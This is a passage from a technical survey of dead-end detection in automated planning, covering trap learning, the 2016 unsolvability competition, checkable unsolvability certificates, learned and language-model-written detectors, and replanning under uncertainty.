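Suppose ten truck deliveries run in parallel and the search has exhausted a region where the first package is stranded at A. For each state in that region, the program starts with one variable that contradicts the goal, such as that package's position. The first truck might still be able to load the package, so the program adds variables until every action either stays in the trap or leads to a recognised dead end. If it adds the first truck's position next, the learned trap involves only that truck and that package, and it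 prunes every state in which they are stranded this way, regardless of the other nine deliveries.

A learned trap may also have exits, as long as each one leads to a state that another detector recognises as a dead end. The trap therefore needs to cover only what the other detector misses. Most detectors that recognise a state also recognise every state reachable from it, so a program that learns one alongside an existing detector has to teach it everything the existing one already covers.

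Steinmetz and Hoffmann compared detectors with and without trap learning on 691 unsolvable tasks. The table separates the 325 tasks with systematically varied budgets from the other 366. Each cell gives the number of tasks solved without and with learning.

| Detector | Varied budgets (325) | Other tasks (366) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34 → 304 | 148 → 141 |
| *h*¹ | 66 → 302 | 149 → 150 |
| *h*² | 158 → 254 | 146 → 149 |
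| approximate merge-and-shrink | 258 → 257 | 150 → 117 |
| pattern databases | 262 → 321 | 187 → 171 |
| state equation | 18 → 262 | 234 → 241 |
| variant of Aidos | 261 → 321 | 283 → 265 |

The state equation considers only how often each action occurs in a plan and requires, roughly, that the actions' combined effects equal the change from the current state to the goal. If no set of counts works, the state is a dead end. This test is strong on puzzles, solving all 23 chessboard tasks, while *h*² solved four. But it ignores preconditions that an action leaves unchanged. In the fuel task, it would accept one loading and one unloading with no driving, which probably explains its poor results on the tasks with tight budgets.

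Pattern databases were the best single detector without learning, solving 449 tasks in total. Aidos, which combines several detectors, won the 2016 unsolvability competition. A variant of Aidos with trap learning added was the strongest program overall, solving 586 tasks compared with 558 for the original. It omits two of the original's techniques because they do not work together with trap learning.

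The gain from learning comes almost entirely from the tasks with varied budgets. On the others, learning made little difference or hurt performance. In the peg solitaire tasks, a trap learned in one region never applied to another, so learning added overhead without reducing the search. Traps computed in advance helped very little on these benchmarks. Those with up to two facts raised the total from 182 tasks to 199, while learning raised it to 445.

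These figures are nine years old, and work on learning during search continued after them, for example in Steinmetz's *Conflict-Driven Learning in AI Planning State-Space Search* (2022). The figures are a reliable guide to which ideas suit which kind of task, but Aidos with learned traps may no longer be the strongest detector in 2026.

### Time per state and states saved

A detector saves time only if it reduces the number of states searched by a larger factor than it increases the time spent on each one. If expanding a state takes one unit of time and testing it takes nine, the search spends ten times as long on each state, so the detector has to cut the number of states by more than a factor of ten. A factor of 400 makes nearly any test worthwhile, while in peg solitaire even a fast test slows the search overall.

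A perfect detector is not necessarily the best choice. In the 2017 comparison, a version of merge-and-shrink that recognises every dead end solved 427 tasks, fewer than the pattern databases, which miss some dead ends. A program with a perfect detector can prove a task unsolvable without search, but for many tasks it ran out of time or memory before it finished building the detector.

Replacing the heuristic with a formula can reduce the computation per state. *Critical-Path Dead-End Detection versus NoGoods* proves that a formula computed once before the search can recognise exactly the same dead ends as a critical-path heuristic. The formula is large, so this result is mostly of theoretical interest. In practice, the program gradually strengthens a formula using states it has already tested, which lets it skip some later heuristic computations.

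Most of these experiments use unsolvable tasks, where the planner has to rule out every reachable state, so every region it prunes saves search. On a solvable task, the planner needs only one plan and may never enter most of those regions. Hoffmann and colleagues reported limited success when they used their merge-and-shrink detectors on solvable tasks. In Steinmetz and Hoffmann's 2016 experiments, half the tasks had a budget large enough for a plan. Among those, the learning search solved 72 of 150 Rovers tasks and an ordinary planner solved 6. In NoMystery, the ordinary planner solved 77 tasks and the learning search solved 55, with most of the difference coming from the tasks with the largest budgets.

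## The 2016 unsolvability competition and proofs a machine can check

The developers of the detectors ran most of the experiments in the last section and chose the tasks themselves. In a competition, someone else chooses the tasks, and all programs get the same ones. *Unplannability IPC Track* (Muise and Lipovetzky, 2015) proposed a competition for unsolvable tasks, following the contests for logic solvers, which have a separate track for formulas without a solution. Muise and Lipovetzky ran it in 2016 as the Unsolvability International Planning Competition.

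### Rules and entrants

According to the organisers' page, *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*, each program had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task and could answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". It earned points only for identifying unsolvable tasks, and running time broke ties. The organisers added solvable tasks to discourage guessing, and a program that called one of them unsolvable lost its whole score for that domain.

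The organisers published the entrants' short descriptions of their programs in one volume, which begins with Haslum's *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* (2016). The entrants included:

| Program | Entered by | Method in brief |
|---|---|---|
| h++ | Haslum | delete relaxation, made stricter until it has no plan |
| Dead-end pattern database | Pommerening and Seipp | projections onto a few variables, then breadth-first search |
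| Reachlunch | Balyo and Suda | a short depth-first search, then a logic solver |
| iProverPlan | Korovin and Suda | a theorem prover that works on action schemas |
| SymPA | Torralba | search through whole sets of states, forwards and backwards |
| MS-unsat | Torralba, Hoffmann and Kissmann | exact merge-and-shrink, without search |
| SimulationDominance | the same three | search that skips states no better than one already seen |
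| Decoupled search | Gnad, Torralba and colleagues | search over a central part of the task, with the other parts handled separately |
| Django | Gnad, Steinmetz and Hoffmann | delete relaxation for some of the variables |
| CLone | Steinmetz and Hoffmann | learning from dead ends during search |
| Aidos | Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues | several methods, one after another |

### Results

Aidos won the competition. Each of its three versions proved more tasks unsolvable than any other competitor, according to *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), the page for its published code. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Downward Aidos*, later reran the versions and their components on the competition hardware to find out why. The figures below come from that rerun, not the official scores. The 15 domains contained 455 tasks, of which 338 were unsolvable according to the counts in Eriksson,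 Röger and Helmert (2017), *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*.

| Program | Tasks proved unsolvable | Without preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Aidos 1 | 263 | 243 |
| Aidos 2 | 261 | 241 |
| Aidos 3 | 251 | 229 |
| Potentials alone | 234 | 200 |
| Pattern databases alone | 195 | 173 |
| Breadth-first search alone | 174 | 137 |
| Resource detection alone | 34 | 48 |

The preprocessing step uses *h*² to find pairs of facts that can never be true together, and removes actions that no plan can use. It helped breadth-first search, the simplest method, enough to prove two thirds as many tasks unsolvable as the winner did. Resource detection looks for a variable that can only decrease, such as fuel. It found one in only three domains, and pattern databases did at least as well in those domains.

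Potentials are the strongest component. The program gives each fact, or pair of facts, a weight, and a state's potential is the sum of the weights of the facts or pairs that hold in it. If no action lowers the potential, and the initial state has a higher potential than every goal state, the task has no plan. Both conditions are linear in the weights, so a standard linear programming solver can look for suitable weights.

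In one puzzle from the team's own test set, for example, pebbles fill the corner square of a board and the two squares next to it. A move removes a pebble from square (*x*,*y*) and puts new ones on (*x*+1,*y*) and (*x*,*y*+1), which must both be empty. The goal is to clear the three starting squares.

If the squares are numbered from 0 and a pebble on (*x*,*y*) has weight 1/2ˣ⁺ʸ, each move replaces one pebble with two of half its weight, so the total weight stays at its starting value of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. With one pebble on every square, an infinite board would hold a total weight of 4. The three starting squares account for 2 of that, so the remaining squares of any finite board can hold less than 2. The goal is therefore unreachable on a board of any size. In the competition domain called chessboard-pebbling, which appears to be this puzzle, potentials proved all 23 tasks unsolvable, while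 breadth-first search proved 6.

Seipp and colleagues also judged which component mattered most in each domain:

| Most useful component | Domains |
|---|---|
| Potentials, in two cases with preprocessing | chessboard-pebbling, pegsol-row5, tetris, bag-gripper, bag-transport |
| Pattern databases | bag-barman, over-nomystery, over-rovers, over-tpp (resource detection did about as well) |
| Breadth-first search | cave-diving, diagnosis, pegsol, sliding-tiles |
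| Several did equally well | bottleneck, document-transfer |

Breadth-first search "won" partly because almost every technique identified all the unsolvable tasks in pegsol, and because the sliding-tile puzzles were either too easy or too hard for all of them.

### How much the ranking means

The Aidos team chose the planner's components and their time limits using its own collection of 928 tasks. Ten of the 15 competition domains appear, from their names and descriptions, to resemble domains in that collection, which could have given Aidos an advantage. Any advantage seems to have been small, since Aidos 1 proved unsolvability for 179 of the 226 unsolvable tasks in those ten domains (79 percent) and 84 of the 112 in the other five (75 percent).

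The order among the three versions means less, because Aidos 1 and Aidos 2 differ by two tasks. *Competitions in AI* (2023) analysed 17 tracks from competitions in logic solving, planning and image recognition, and found that slight changes to the set of tasks changed the ranks of many programs.

Neither the rules nor the Aidos paper mentions a program that called a solvable task unsolvable. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because neither gives the other entrants' results. The safeguard also had gaps. Aidos proved every task in bottleneck, chessboard-pebbling and tetris unsolvable, so a program that always answered "unsolvable" would have earned full marks on the 68 tasks in these domains.

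The competition does not seem to have had a successor. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition*, by Coles, Coles and colleagues, lists the tracks up to 2018 and shows an unsolvability track only for 2016.

### Why "unsolvable" is hard to trust

If a planner returns a plan, a simple program can check it by applying the actions one by one. An answer of "unsolvable" comes with no plan to check, and Eriksson, Röger and Helmert write in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* that users had to trust the planner blindly.

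Planners have bugs. During the competition, a translation error made Aidos crash on some tasks in the diagnosis domain. After the error was fixed, Aidos 1 proved 11 diagnosis tasks unsolvable instead of 6. A crash is easy to notice, but a bug that makes a planner prune the wrong state may just produce the answer "unsolvable", and the competition awarded a point for that answer whenever the task happened to be unsolvable.

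Published algorithms can also be wrong. Eriksson and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several flawed versions of partial-order reduction, a family of techniques that avoid trying the same actions in different orders. The organisers of the International Planning Competition (2023) still reported bugs in that year's planners.

### Inductive certificates

The argument about the pebbles does not depend on trusting a search. It describes a set of states, those with a total weight of at least 2, which contains the start, contains no goal state and cannot be left. Eriksson and colleagues turned this pattern into a general format for proofs. An inductive certificate for a state *s* is a set *S* of states such that

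1. *s* is in *S*;
2. *S* contains no goal state;
3. every action applied in a state of *S* leads to a state of *S*.

No sequence of actions from *s* can leave *S*, so none can reach a goal state. Conversely, every dead end has a certificate, because the set of all states reachable from it meets the three conditions.

In the truck task with two one-way roads, the state with the truck at B and the package at A is a dead end. The trap from the last section, "package at A and truck at B or C", is not a valid certificate for this. It fails the second condition because some of the 128 sets of facts have the package at both A and C, and those count as goal states. One valid certificate is the set of all states in which "truck at A", "package at B", "package at C" and "package in truck" are all false.

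1. In the dead end, all four are false.
2. The goal needs "package at C", which is false throughout the set.
3. Loading needs the truck at A or the package at B or C, and unloading needs the package in the truck, so none of these actions applies. The drive from A needs the truck at A. Only the drive from B to C remains, and it makes none of the four facts true.

The set contains eight states, six of them physically impossible. These six don't invalidate the certificate, which may be much larger than the set of reachable states as long as it is closed and contains no goal states.

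The failed attempt shows that a proof relying on facts being mutually exclusive must also prove that they are. A certificate for one of Lipovetzky and colleagues' traps must therefore prove the exclusions that their program uses.

### Checking a certificate quickly

A certificate may contain billions of states, so the planner has to describe it by a formula. The truck certificate, for example, needs only four negated facts. For arbitrary formulas, however, checking the conditions can itself be intractable. Eriksson and colleagues proved that the check takes polynomial time for three formats:

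- binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one fact after another in a fixed order;
- 2-CNF formulas, which consist of conditions that each mention at most two facts, such as "not *p* or not *q*";
- Horn formulas, in which each condition has at most one fact that is not negated.

Checking a certificate takes time polynomial in its size, but some certificates must be enormous. If every unsolvable task had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly anyone believes.

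A single formula is often an awkward way to describe what a search has done, so the format also allows a family of sets. In a Sokoban example from the shorter paper by Eriksson and colleagues, a box starts in the middle row of a small maze, and a heuristic detects that pushing it up or down a row leads to a dead end. The search examines only the states in which the player walks around the unmoved box. The certificate consists of one small set for each of those states, plus the two sets "box in the upper row" and "box in the lower row". To confirm that no action leads out of the union, the checker only has to find, for each set and each action, one set in the family that contains all the resulting states.

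Planners can produce such certificates for the delete relaxation, critical-path heuristics, pattern databases, the usual form of merge-and-shrink, and search that uses any one of these. The 2017 paper does not cover potentials, which were the most successful component of Aidos. It leaves partial-order reduction, which Aidos also used, to future work.

Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to the planner Fast Downward and wrote a separate checker. They ran both on 702 unsolvable tasks, including those from the competition. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours, each with 2 GB of memory.

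| | Search with *h*¹ | Search with merge-and-shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Proved unsolvable, no certificate | 212 | 223 |
| Proved unsolvable, with certificate | 136 | 191 |
| Certificate confirmed by the checker | 123 | 155 |

The checker confirmed a certificate for 58 percent of the verdicts with *h*¹ and 70 percent of those with merge-and-shrink. Every certificate that it finished checking was valid, and the rest exceeded a limit, most often the time limit. Checking time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the certificate. These were unoptimised first attempts, but a checker that needs up to eight times the planner's time limit would be hard to use in a competition.

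### From certificates to a proof system

All the sets in a family must use the same format. This is a problem for a search that combines heuristics, since *h*² naturally yields Horn formulas and a pattern database yields a decision diagram. Converting one into the other can make the representation far larger.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert addressed this in 2018 with a proof system in which a proof consists of many small steps instead of one large set. Some steps are basic statements that the checker tests directly, such as that one set is contained in another. Others apply a fixed rule to earlier steps. One rule establishes that all states in a set are dead ends if the set contains no goal state and every action leads either back into the set or into states already shown to be dead ends. The search can then use results from different heuristics as lemmas, even if they are in different formats.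 *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) compares the two approaches.

*Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* (Eriksson and Helmert, 2020) extended certification to the method behind Reachlunch. The method builds a series of formulas, each describing a set that contains all states reachable within a certain number of steps. It stops when two neighbouring formulas are equal, and the set they describe meets the three conditions for an inductive certificate.

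### What a confirmed certificate guarantees

A user with a confirmed certificate doesn't need to trust the planner. If the checker, a much simpler program, is correct, then the task it read is unsolvable, even if the planner has bugs. But if both programs used a STRIPS task that had been mistranslated from the PDDL files, the certificate would be valid for the wrong task. The certificate also can't reveal modelling mistakes, such as a road missing from the PDDL files.

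The same format would work for irreversible actions. To show that action *a* cannot be undone in *s*, one needs a closed set that contains *a*[*s*] but not *s*. For drive(A,B), the set of all states in which "truck at A" is false is enough. The truck is at A before every such drive and not at A afterwards, and no action leaves the set because no road leads to A. This one set, described by a single negated fact, therefore proves the drive irreversible in every state where it applies.

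None of the reversibility checkers described earlier produces such a proof. In about half of Daum and colleagues' refutations, however, a lost fact is unreachable even under the delete relaxation, so the set of all states containing none of the unreachable facts would serve as the certificate.

Certificates would not have prevented the misleading refutations in GED, the genome domain, because there really is no way back from some of its unreachable states. To prevent the mistake, someone would also have had to show that those states are unreachable.

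## Experiments with dead-end detectors learned from small instances

The detectors and certificates in the last two sections apply to one task at a time. If a planner learns that truck 1 can no longer fetch package 7 from place B, that knowledge is useless in the next task, which has other trucks and packages. A person who had solved a few small delivery puzzles would probably notice the general rule that a package cannot be delivered if it is not yet at its destination and the truck can no longer reach it. This rule holds for any number of places and packages and takes very little computation to apply.

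Several groups have written programs that try to discover rules for recognizing dead ends. The programs explore small tasks completely to find out which states are dead ends, then look for a description of those states that also fits larger tasks. However, a description can fit every state of the small tasks and still be wrong on other tasks.

### Searching for a formula

In 2021, Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp, in *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning*, described a program that works in three steps:

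1. It labels states. A breadth-first search visits every reachable state of a few small tasks and marks each one as solvable or unsolvable. The program keeps up to 10,000 states per domain. It keeps an unsolvable state only if a single action leads there from a solvable one, since those are the states a search most needs to catch.
2. It generates features. Description logic, a restricted form of first-order logic, builds sets of objects out of the domain's predicates, such as "places with a car" or "people at a place with a car". A feature checks whether such a set is empty or compares the sizes of two sets. The program starts with the simplest definitions and produces between 40,000 and 83,000 features per domain.
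3. It selects a few features and combines them into a formula that is true in dead ends and false in solvable states. During a search, a planner could then prune any state in which the formula is true.

Ståhlberg and colleagues compared three methods for the last step. T-PERFECT looks for the simplest set of features that separates every unsolvable training state from every solvable one. For each unsolvable training state, T-SAFE looks for a combination of features that is true in that state but in no solvable training state. It skips states that have no such combination, so it may miss dead ends. The third method is a decision tree, which a standard algorithm builds in seconds but which may misclassify even training states.

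The Spanner domain shows what comes out. A man walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners on the way and tightens nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once, so if he walks past too many of them, he cannot finish. All three methods learned the same formula:

|loose ⊔ ∃at.(∃link⁺.(∃at⁻¹.man))| > |usable|

In the formula, ∃at⁻¹.man is the place where the man is. Putting ∃link⁺ in front gives the places from which the corridor leads to him, which he has already passed. Putting ∃at in front of that gives the things lying there, the spanners he left behind. The union ⊔ adds the loose nuts, and the vertical bars count the elements of a set. A state is therefore a dead end if the loose nuts and abandoned spanners together outnumber the unused spanners. With two loose nuts and three unused spanners, the man can leave one spanner behind without reaching a dead end (2 + 1 is not more than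 3), but not two.

The formula is exact for a one-way corridor of any length, as one can check by hand. The man can use only the spanners he carries or that lie ahead of him, and each tightens one nut. If there are enough, he can solve the task by collecting them all on his way. The delete relaxation detected only 5 percent of the dead ends in the test, because a single spanner can tighten every nut in the relaxed task. The critical-path heuristic *h*³ detected 31 percent, but it is too slow for most large tasks.

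The three methods also agreed in Hiking, where hikers use cars to set up a tent ahead of each day's walk. A state is a dead end exactly when nobody is at a place with a car. This rule is less useful, though, because the delete relaxation already finds all the dead ends in the Hiking test.

### How reliable the formulas were

The test used new tasks, with up to 500 dead ends and 500 solvable states per domain. "Found" is the share of dead ends that a method flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged states that were dead ends.

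| Domain | Training tasks | Delete relaxation found | T-SAFE found | T-SAFE correct | Tree found | Tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 16 | 88% | 36% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Childsnack | 12 | 58% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Hiking | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NoMystery | 24 | 31% | 12% | 87% | 92% | 65% |
| Spanner | 18 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Woodworking | 41 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

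The test tasks were as small as the training tasks because the program had to explore them completely to determine the right answers. The scores are therefore weak evidence about performance on large tasks. Ståhlberg and colleagues also did not run a search with their formulas, so the results don't show how much time the formulas would save.

Results were worst in NoMystery, where fuel is limited. The decision tree found most dead ends but, judging by the table, also flagged about 250 of the 500 solvable states as dead ends. One reason may be that the program ignored all predicates with three arguments, which in NoMystery probably include the fuel needed for each road.

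The errors in Woodworking were smaller. T-PERFECT produced a formula in only three of the domains, including this one, where its formula correctly separated all 9,436 training states but flagged about ten solvable test states as dead ends. The delete relaxation never flags a solvable state as a dead end, and it found every dead end in the test, so the learned formula did worse in this domain.

In Childsnack, where children with and without a gluten allergy need sandwiches, Ståhlberg and colleagues could write an exact rule by hand, but it needs a feature too complex for their generator to reach. T-SAFE still scored 100 percent in testing with a formula made of simpler features. Since that formula cannot be the exact rule they had in mind, it may well fail on a task unlike the twelve it learned from, despite its perfect score.

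### Policies that keep away from dead ends

A dead-end detector only identifies states to avoid, while a general policy also selects actions in every task of a domain. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, learn such policies for FOND domains, where an action may have several outcomes. A dead end here is a state from which no strong cyclic plan exists, though the goal may still be reachable from it if actions have favorable outcomes.

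The main theorem splits the problem into a set of rules that would solve every task if the agent could choose the outcome of each action, and a set of constraints that describe the dead ends. The agent may take an action only if at least one of its outcomes fits a rule and none fits a constraint. If the constraints cover every reachable dead end, and the agent can follow the rules while avoiding outcomes that fit a constraint, the policy solves every task.

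In Acrobatics, for example, an acrobat has to reach the far end of a beam whose only ladder is at the start. Walking along the beam may end in a harmless fall. Jumping is quicker but may break a leg, after which the acrobat can never move again. The program learned two rules and one constraint:

- On the beam with both legs intact, get closer to the goal.
- On the ground with both legs intact, climb up or move away from the goal, which means towards the ladder.
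- Never risk being on the ground with a broken leg.

The first rule alone would allow jumping, since a successful jump gets the acrobat closer. The constraint forbids it because the acrobat could break a leg.

Hofmann and Geffner's program starts with the smallest task, learns a policy and tries it on the next task. If the policy fails, the program adds that task to the training set and learns again. The program counts a task as solved if ten simulated runs all succeed, which is strong evidence but not proof that the policy solves the task.

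In 7 of 12 domains, the learned policy solved every task, including some much larger than the training tasks. In Islands, a person can swim and may drown, or can cross a bridge after moving any monkeys off it. The policy learned from 4 Islands tasks with up to 32 objects solved all 300 tasks, the largest of which had 83 objects. Hofmann and Geffner also proved by hand that the policies for Acrobatics, Islands, Doors and a version of Blocksworld solve every solvable task.

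But these totals overstate how well the program handled dead ends. In four of the seven domains it learned no constraints, presumably because there were no dead ends to avoid. It fully solved only three of the eight domains in which it learned constraints.

A variant raised this to five domains. It describes forbidden steps instead of forbidden states, so a constraint can refer to a change in a quantity as well as its value. After training on four tasks with at most five objects, the variant solved all 980 tasks in Tireworld, a domain about driving with the risk of a flat tyre. The state-based version had solved seven of them. In the three remaining domains, small tasks were not enough to learn from, and larger ones exceeded the solver's limits.

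### Graph neural networks

Neural networks can learn from larger tasks and do not need a list of candidate features. A graph neural network for planning stores a list of numbers for each object. In each of a fixed number of rounds, it updates an object's numbers using those of the objects that appear with it in a fact. It then combines all the numbers into one value for the state, usually an estimate of the distance to the goal, and a policy moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest value. The same network works for any number of objects. If training gives dead ends a very high value, the policy will tend to avoid them.

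However, such a network cannot recognise some dead ends, no matter how long it trains. Roughly, it can distinguish two states only if they differ in a property that first-order logic can express with two variables and counting. "Somewhere behind the man" in the Spanner domain is not such a property, because the corridor may have any length. After ten rounds, the numbers for a spanner depend only on objects up to ten steps away, so the network cannot detect whether a man further off has passed it. A modeller can avoid this by adding the missing relation to each state as an extra fact, such as "place *x* leads to place *y*", but has to know which relation is missing.

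Hofmann and Geffner object to learned networks mainly because nobody can inspect them and prove them correct, as they did for four of their own policies.

### Planning programs written by language models

A language model can write a planning heuristic as ordinary code that people can read. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), the model receives a PDDL domain, two example tasks and sample heuristics for other domains, and writes a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp requested 25 functions per domain, ran each on training tasks and kept the best.

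The functions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 373 of 720 test tasks. FF's heuristic solved 243 in the same planner, and the best general-purpose heuristic in a much faster planner solved 324. The test tasks were far larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, they had up to 488 blocks, compared with at most 29 in training.

The biggest relative gain was in Spanner, where DeepSeek R1's function solved 70 of 90 tasks and every general-purpose heuristic solved 30. The function assigns each loose nut the nearest spanner that is still available. If it runs out of spanners, it adds a large number to the estimate. This amounts to a dead-end detector, but because the number is finite, the search puts such states at the back of the queue rather than discarding them. A mistake in the function can slow the search but cannot produce an invalid plan, since the search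 checks every action.

In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), Chen, Zenn and colleagues had language models write whole policies as Python programs, which they report are provably sound relative to the PDDL domain. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) uses such heuristics in planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. Its prompt instructs the model to combine two or three lower bounds on the remaining cost. An infinite value from a true lower bound would prove a dead end, but the instruction does not guarantee that the model writes a true lower bound.

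Newer language models can also solve planning tasks without a separate planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that GPT-3.5 solved none of their new competition-style tasks, while GPT-5 did about as well as strong conventional planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive even when meaningless symbols replaced all the names in the tasks.

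### Can language models tell that a task has no solution?

Recognising that no plan exists is a different skill from finding one. The most recent scores come from *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026), a set of 1,000 scheduling, routing and allocation problems in Bangla. In one problem, a student must spend 10 minutes printing an admission card at a shop that opens at 8:00, then travel 25 minutes to an exam. She can do this if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30. Small changes like this make 256 of the problems infeasible.

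| Model | Infeasible problems recognised | Feasible problems wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 64.1% | 41.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol missed one infeasible problem and wrongly rejected six feasible ones. Both columns are needed to interpret Qwen's two rows. Without reasoning, it caught nearly two thirds of the infeasible problems, but mostly because it called so many problems infeasible.

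These results are encouraging, but the problems involve constraints on times and quantities, and a model may need only some arithmetic to detect the conflict. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal can be much harder.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested whether language models recognise unsolvable planning tasks, using models that are now well out of date (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions). They described 50 PDDL tasks in ordinary language and made ten of them unsolvable, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 percent. They called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognised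 only three of the ten unsolvable ones.

Current models may do much better than this low score suggests. Testing models like GPT-6.1 Sol on the same tasks would show whether they do. Other benchmarks are closer to the work of software agents. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), for example, creates unsolvable tasks by removing a necessary tool, withholding information or adding contradictory requirements.

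All three benchmarks use tasks that are impossible from the start. To avoid dead ends, an agent instead needs to recognise when its next action would make a solvable task impossible.

### Which mistakes matter

A learned detector can be wrong in two ways, and the consequences depend on who uses it.

| Mistake | In a search | For an agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a solvable state | May discard the only plan | Avoids a harmless action, and may have none left |
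| Misses a dead end | Wastes time | May lose the goal for good |

This is why researchers use the word "sound" in opposite senses. Steinmetz and Hoffmann call a detector sound if it never flags a solvable state, whereas Hofmann and Geffner, whose policies choose actions, call a set of constraints sound if it covers every reachable dead end.

A search can safely use an unreliable detector if it doesn't prune the states the detector flags. In *Combining Policies and Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Musayev sorts the queued states first by whether they appear unsolvable and then by FF's estimate. A wrongly flagged state waits longer but stays in the queue. DeepSeek R1's penalty for missing spanners works in much the same way.

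An acting agent has no such easy remedy. In NoMystery, T-SAFE would have let it enter 88 percent of the dead ends in the test, and the decision tree would have barred it from about half of the solvable states. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that a separate program should block any action whose preconditions are false before the agent carries it out. Most of their agents' failed runs ended with an action of this kind, though they leave open whether the agents would have recovered after a block. But this check would not stop the truck from driving off without the package, because all the preconditions for driving are met.

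A proof for the whole domain rules out both mistakes, but only for the tasks it covers. The proof for the Spanner formula relies on the corridor being one-way. Corrêa and colleagues point out in their paper on generated heuristics that the PDDL domain allows any connections between places, although the published tasks are all one-way corridors. If the corridor formed a ring, every place would lead back to the man, so the formula would count every spanner on the floor as left behind, including the ones he is about to reach. A planner that relied on the formula would then report that a solvable task with one nut, one spanner and a short walk between them has no solution.

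## Experiments with agents that act under chance or time pressure

The detectors in the last three sections mostly served planners that could search as long as they needed before acting, on tasks where every action has one known result. An agent whose actions can fail may reach a dead end that its plan never enters, and an agent that must act before its search finishes may enter a dead end it has not yet examined.

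### Replanning after a surprise

FF-Replan, the winner of the 2004 probabilistic competition, uses the ordinary planner FF to plan as if everything will go well, and replans when it doesn't. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two versions. The version that won keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. The later version uses the all-outcomes determinization, which turns every outcome into a separate action, so FF can choose whichever outcome suits its plan.

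In one travel problem from 2004, each step of a journey needs a "complete" action that rarely succeeds. The most-likely version assumed this action never works and failed in all 30 attempts. The all-outcomes version retried the action after each failure and succeeded in all 30.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the nine domains of the 2006 competition, with 15 problems per domain and 30 attempts per problem. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal for it and for FPG, the official winner.

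| Domain | Dead ends | FF-Replan | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 86% | 63% |
| Elevators | no | 93% | 76% |
| Random | no | 100% | 65% |
| Zenoworld | no | 100% | 27% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | yes | 52% | 43% |
| Drive | yes | 71% | 56% |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54% | 23% |
| Schedule | yes | 51% | 54% |
| Tireworld | yes | 82% | 75% |

FF-Replan averaged 95 percent in the domains without dead ends and 62 percent in those with them. It still beat FPG in four of the five domains with dead ends, but Yoon and colleagues found that many of the Tireworld problems did not require a careful choice of route, and that FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky in the rest.

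The 2004 problems show the weakness more clearly. In that year's exploding-block problem, putting a block down may set off an explosion that destroys whatever is underneath. The best strategy is to put each block on something dispensable until it has exploded, then build the tower. FF-Replan instead makes plans in which nothing explodes. The results table lists 5 successes in 30 attempts for the all-outcomes version and 3 for the most-likely version, though according to the text only the all-outcomes version had any. Every other entrant scored zero, including planners that reasoned about probabilities.

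In a 2004 driving problem, one route had spare tyres and the other had none. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while one competitor did so in all 30. The most-likely version left flat tyres out of its model. The all-outcomes version included them but planned as if it could choose to avoid them, so including them did not help.

Even a little lookahead helps. Yoon and colleagues built a prototype that simulates each action several times, using FF-Replan to choose the actions that follow, and picks the action with the best average result. It did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 exploding blocks problems.

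### Explaining a dead end in a few facts

To avoid dead ends, a planner must recognise them, a dead end here being a state from which the goal is out of reach even with the best luck. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2010) observe in *SixthSense* that a problem may have millions of dead ends but only a few reasons for them. For example, a Mars rover that has flipped upside down cannot reach its goal, wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point. Their program searches for these reasons, expressed as "nogoods", which are short combinations of true and false facts that occur only in dead ends.

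SixthSense builds a nogood from successes as well as failures. It works backwards through some plans that reach the goal to find the conditions under which each one succeeds. No dead end can satisfy any of these conditions, so a nogood has to contradict all of them.

In the truck task with two one-way roads, the conditions include "package at C", "truck at B and package in truck", "truck at B and package at B" and "truck at A and package at A". For the dead end with the truck at B and the package at A, the program might proceed as follows:

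1. It contradicts each condition by negating one of its facts, and prefers negations that are common in the dead ends found so far. One possible result is that "package at C", "package in truck", "package at B" and "truck at A" are all false.
2. It verifies this candidate with a planning graph, a quick test that can show a goal to be unreachable. The test starts from a merged state in which the four facts are false and every other fact is both true and false at once. Driving from B to C is the only action that applies, and it does not help, so the candidate passes.
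3. It drops each fact in turn and repeats the test. If "truck at A" may be true, the truck can load the package and deliver it, so that condition has to stay. The condition on "package at C" can go, because the test only considers states that have not reached the goal.

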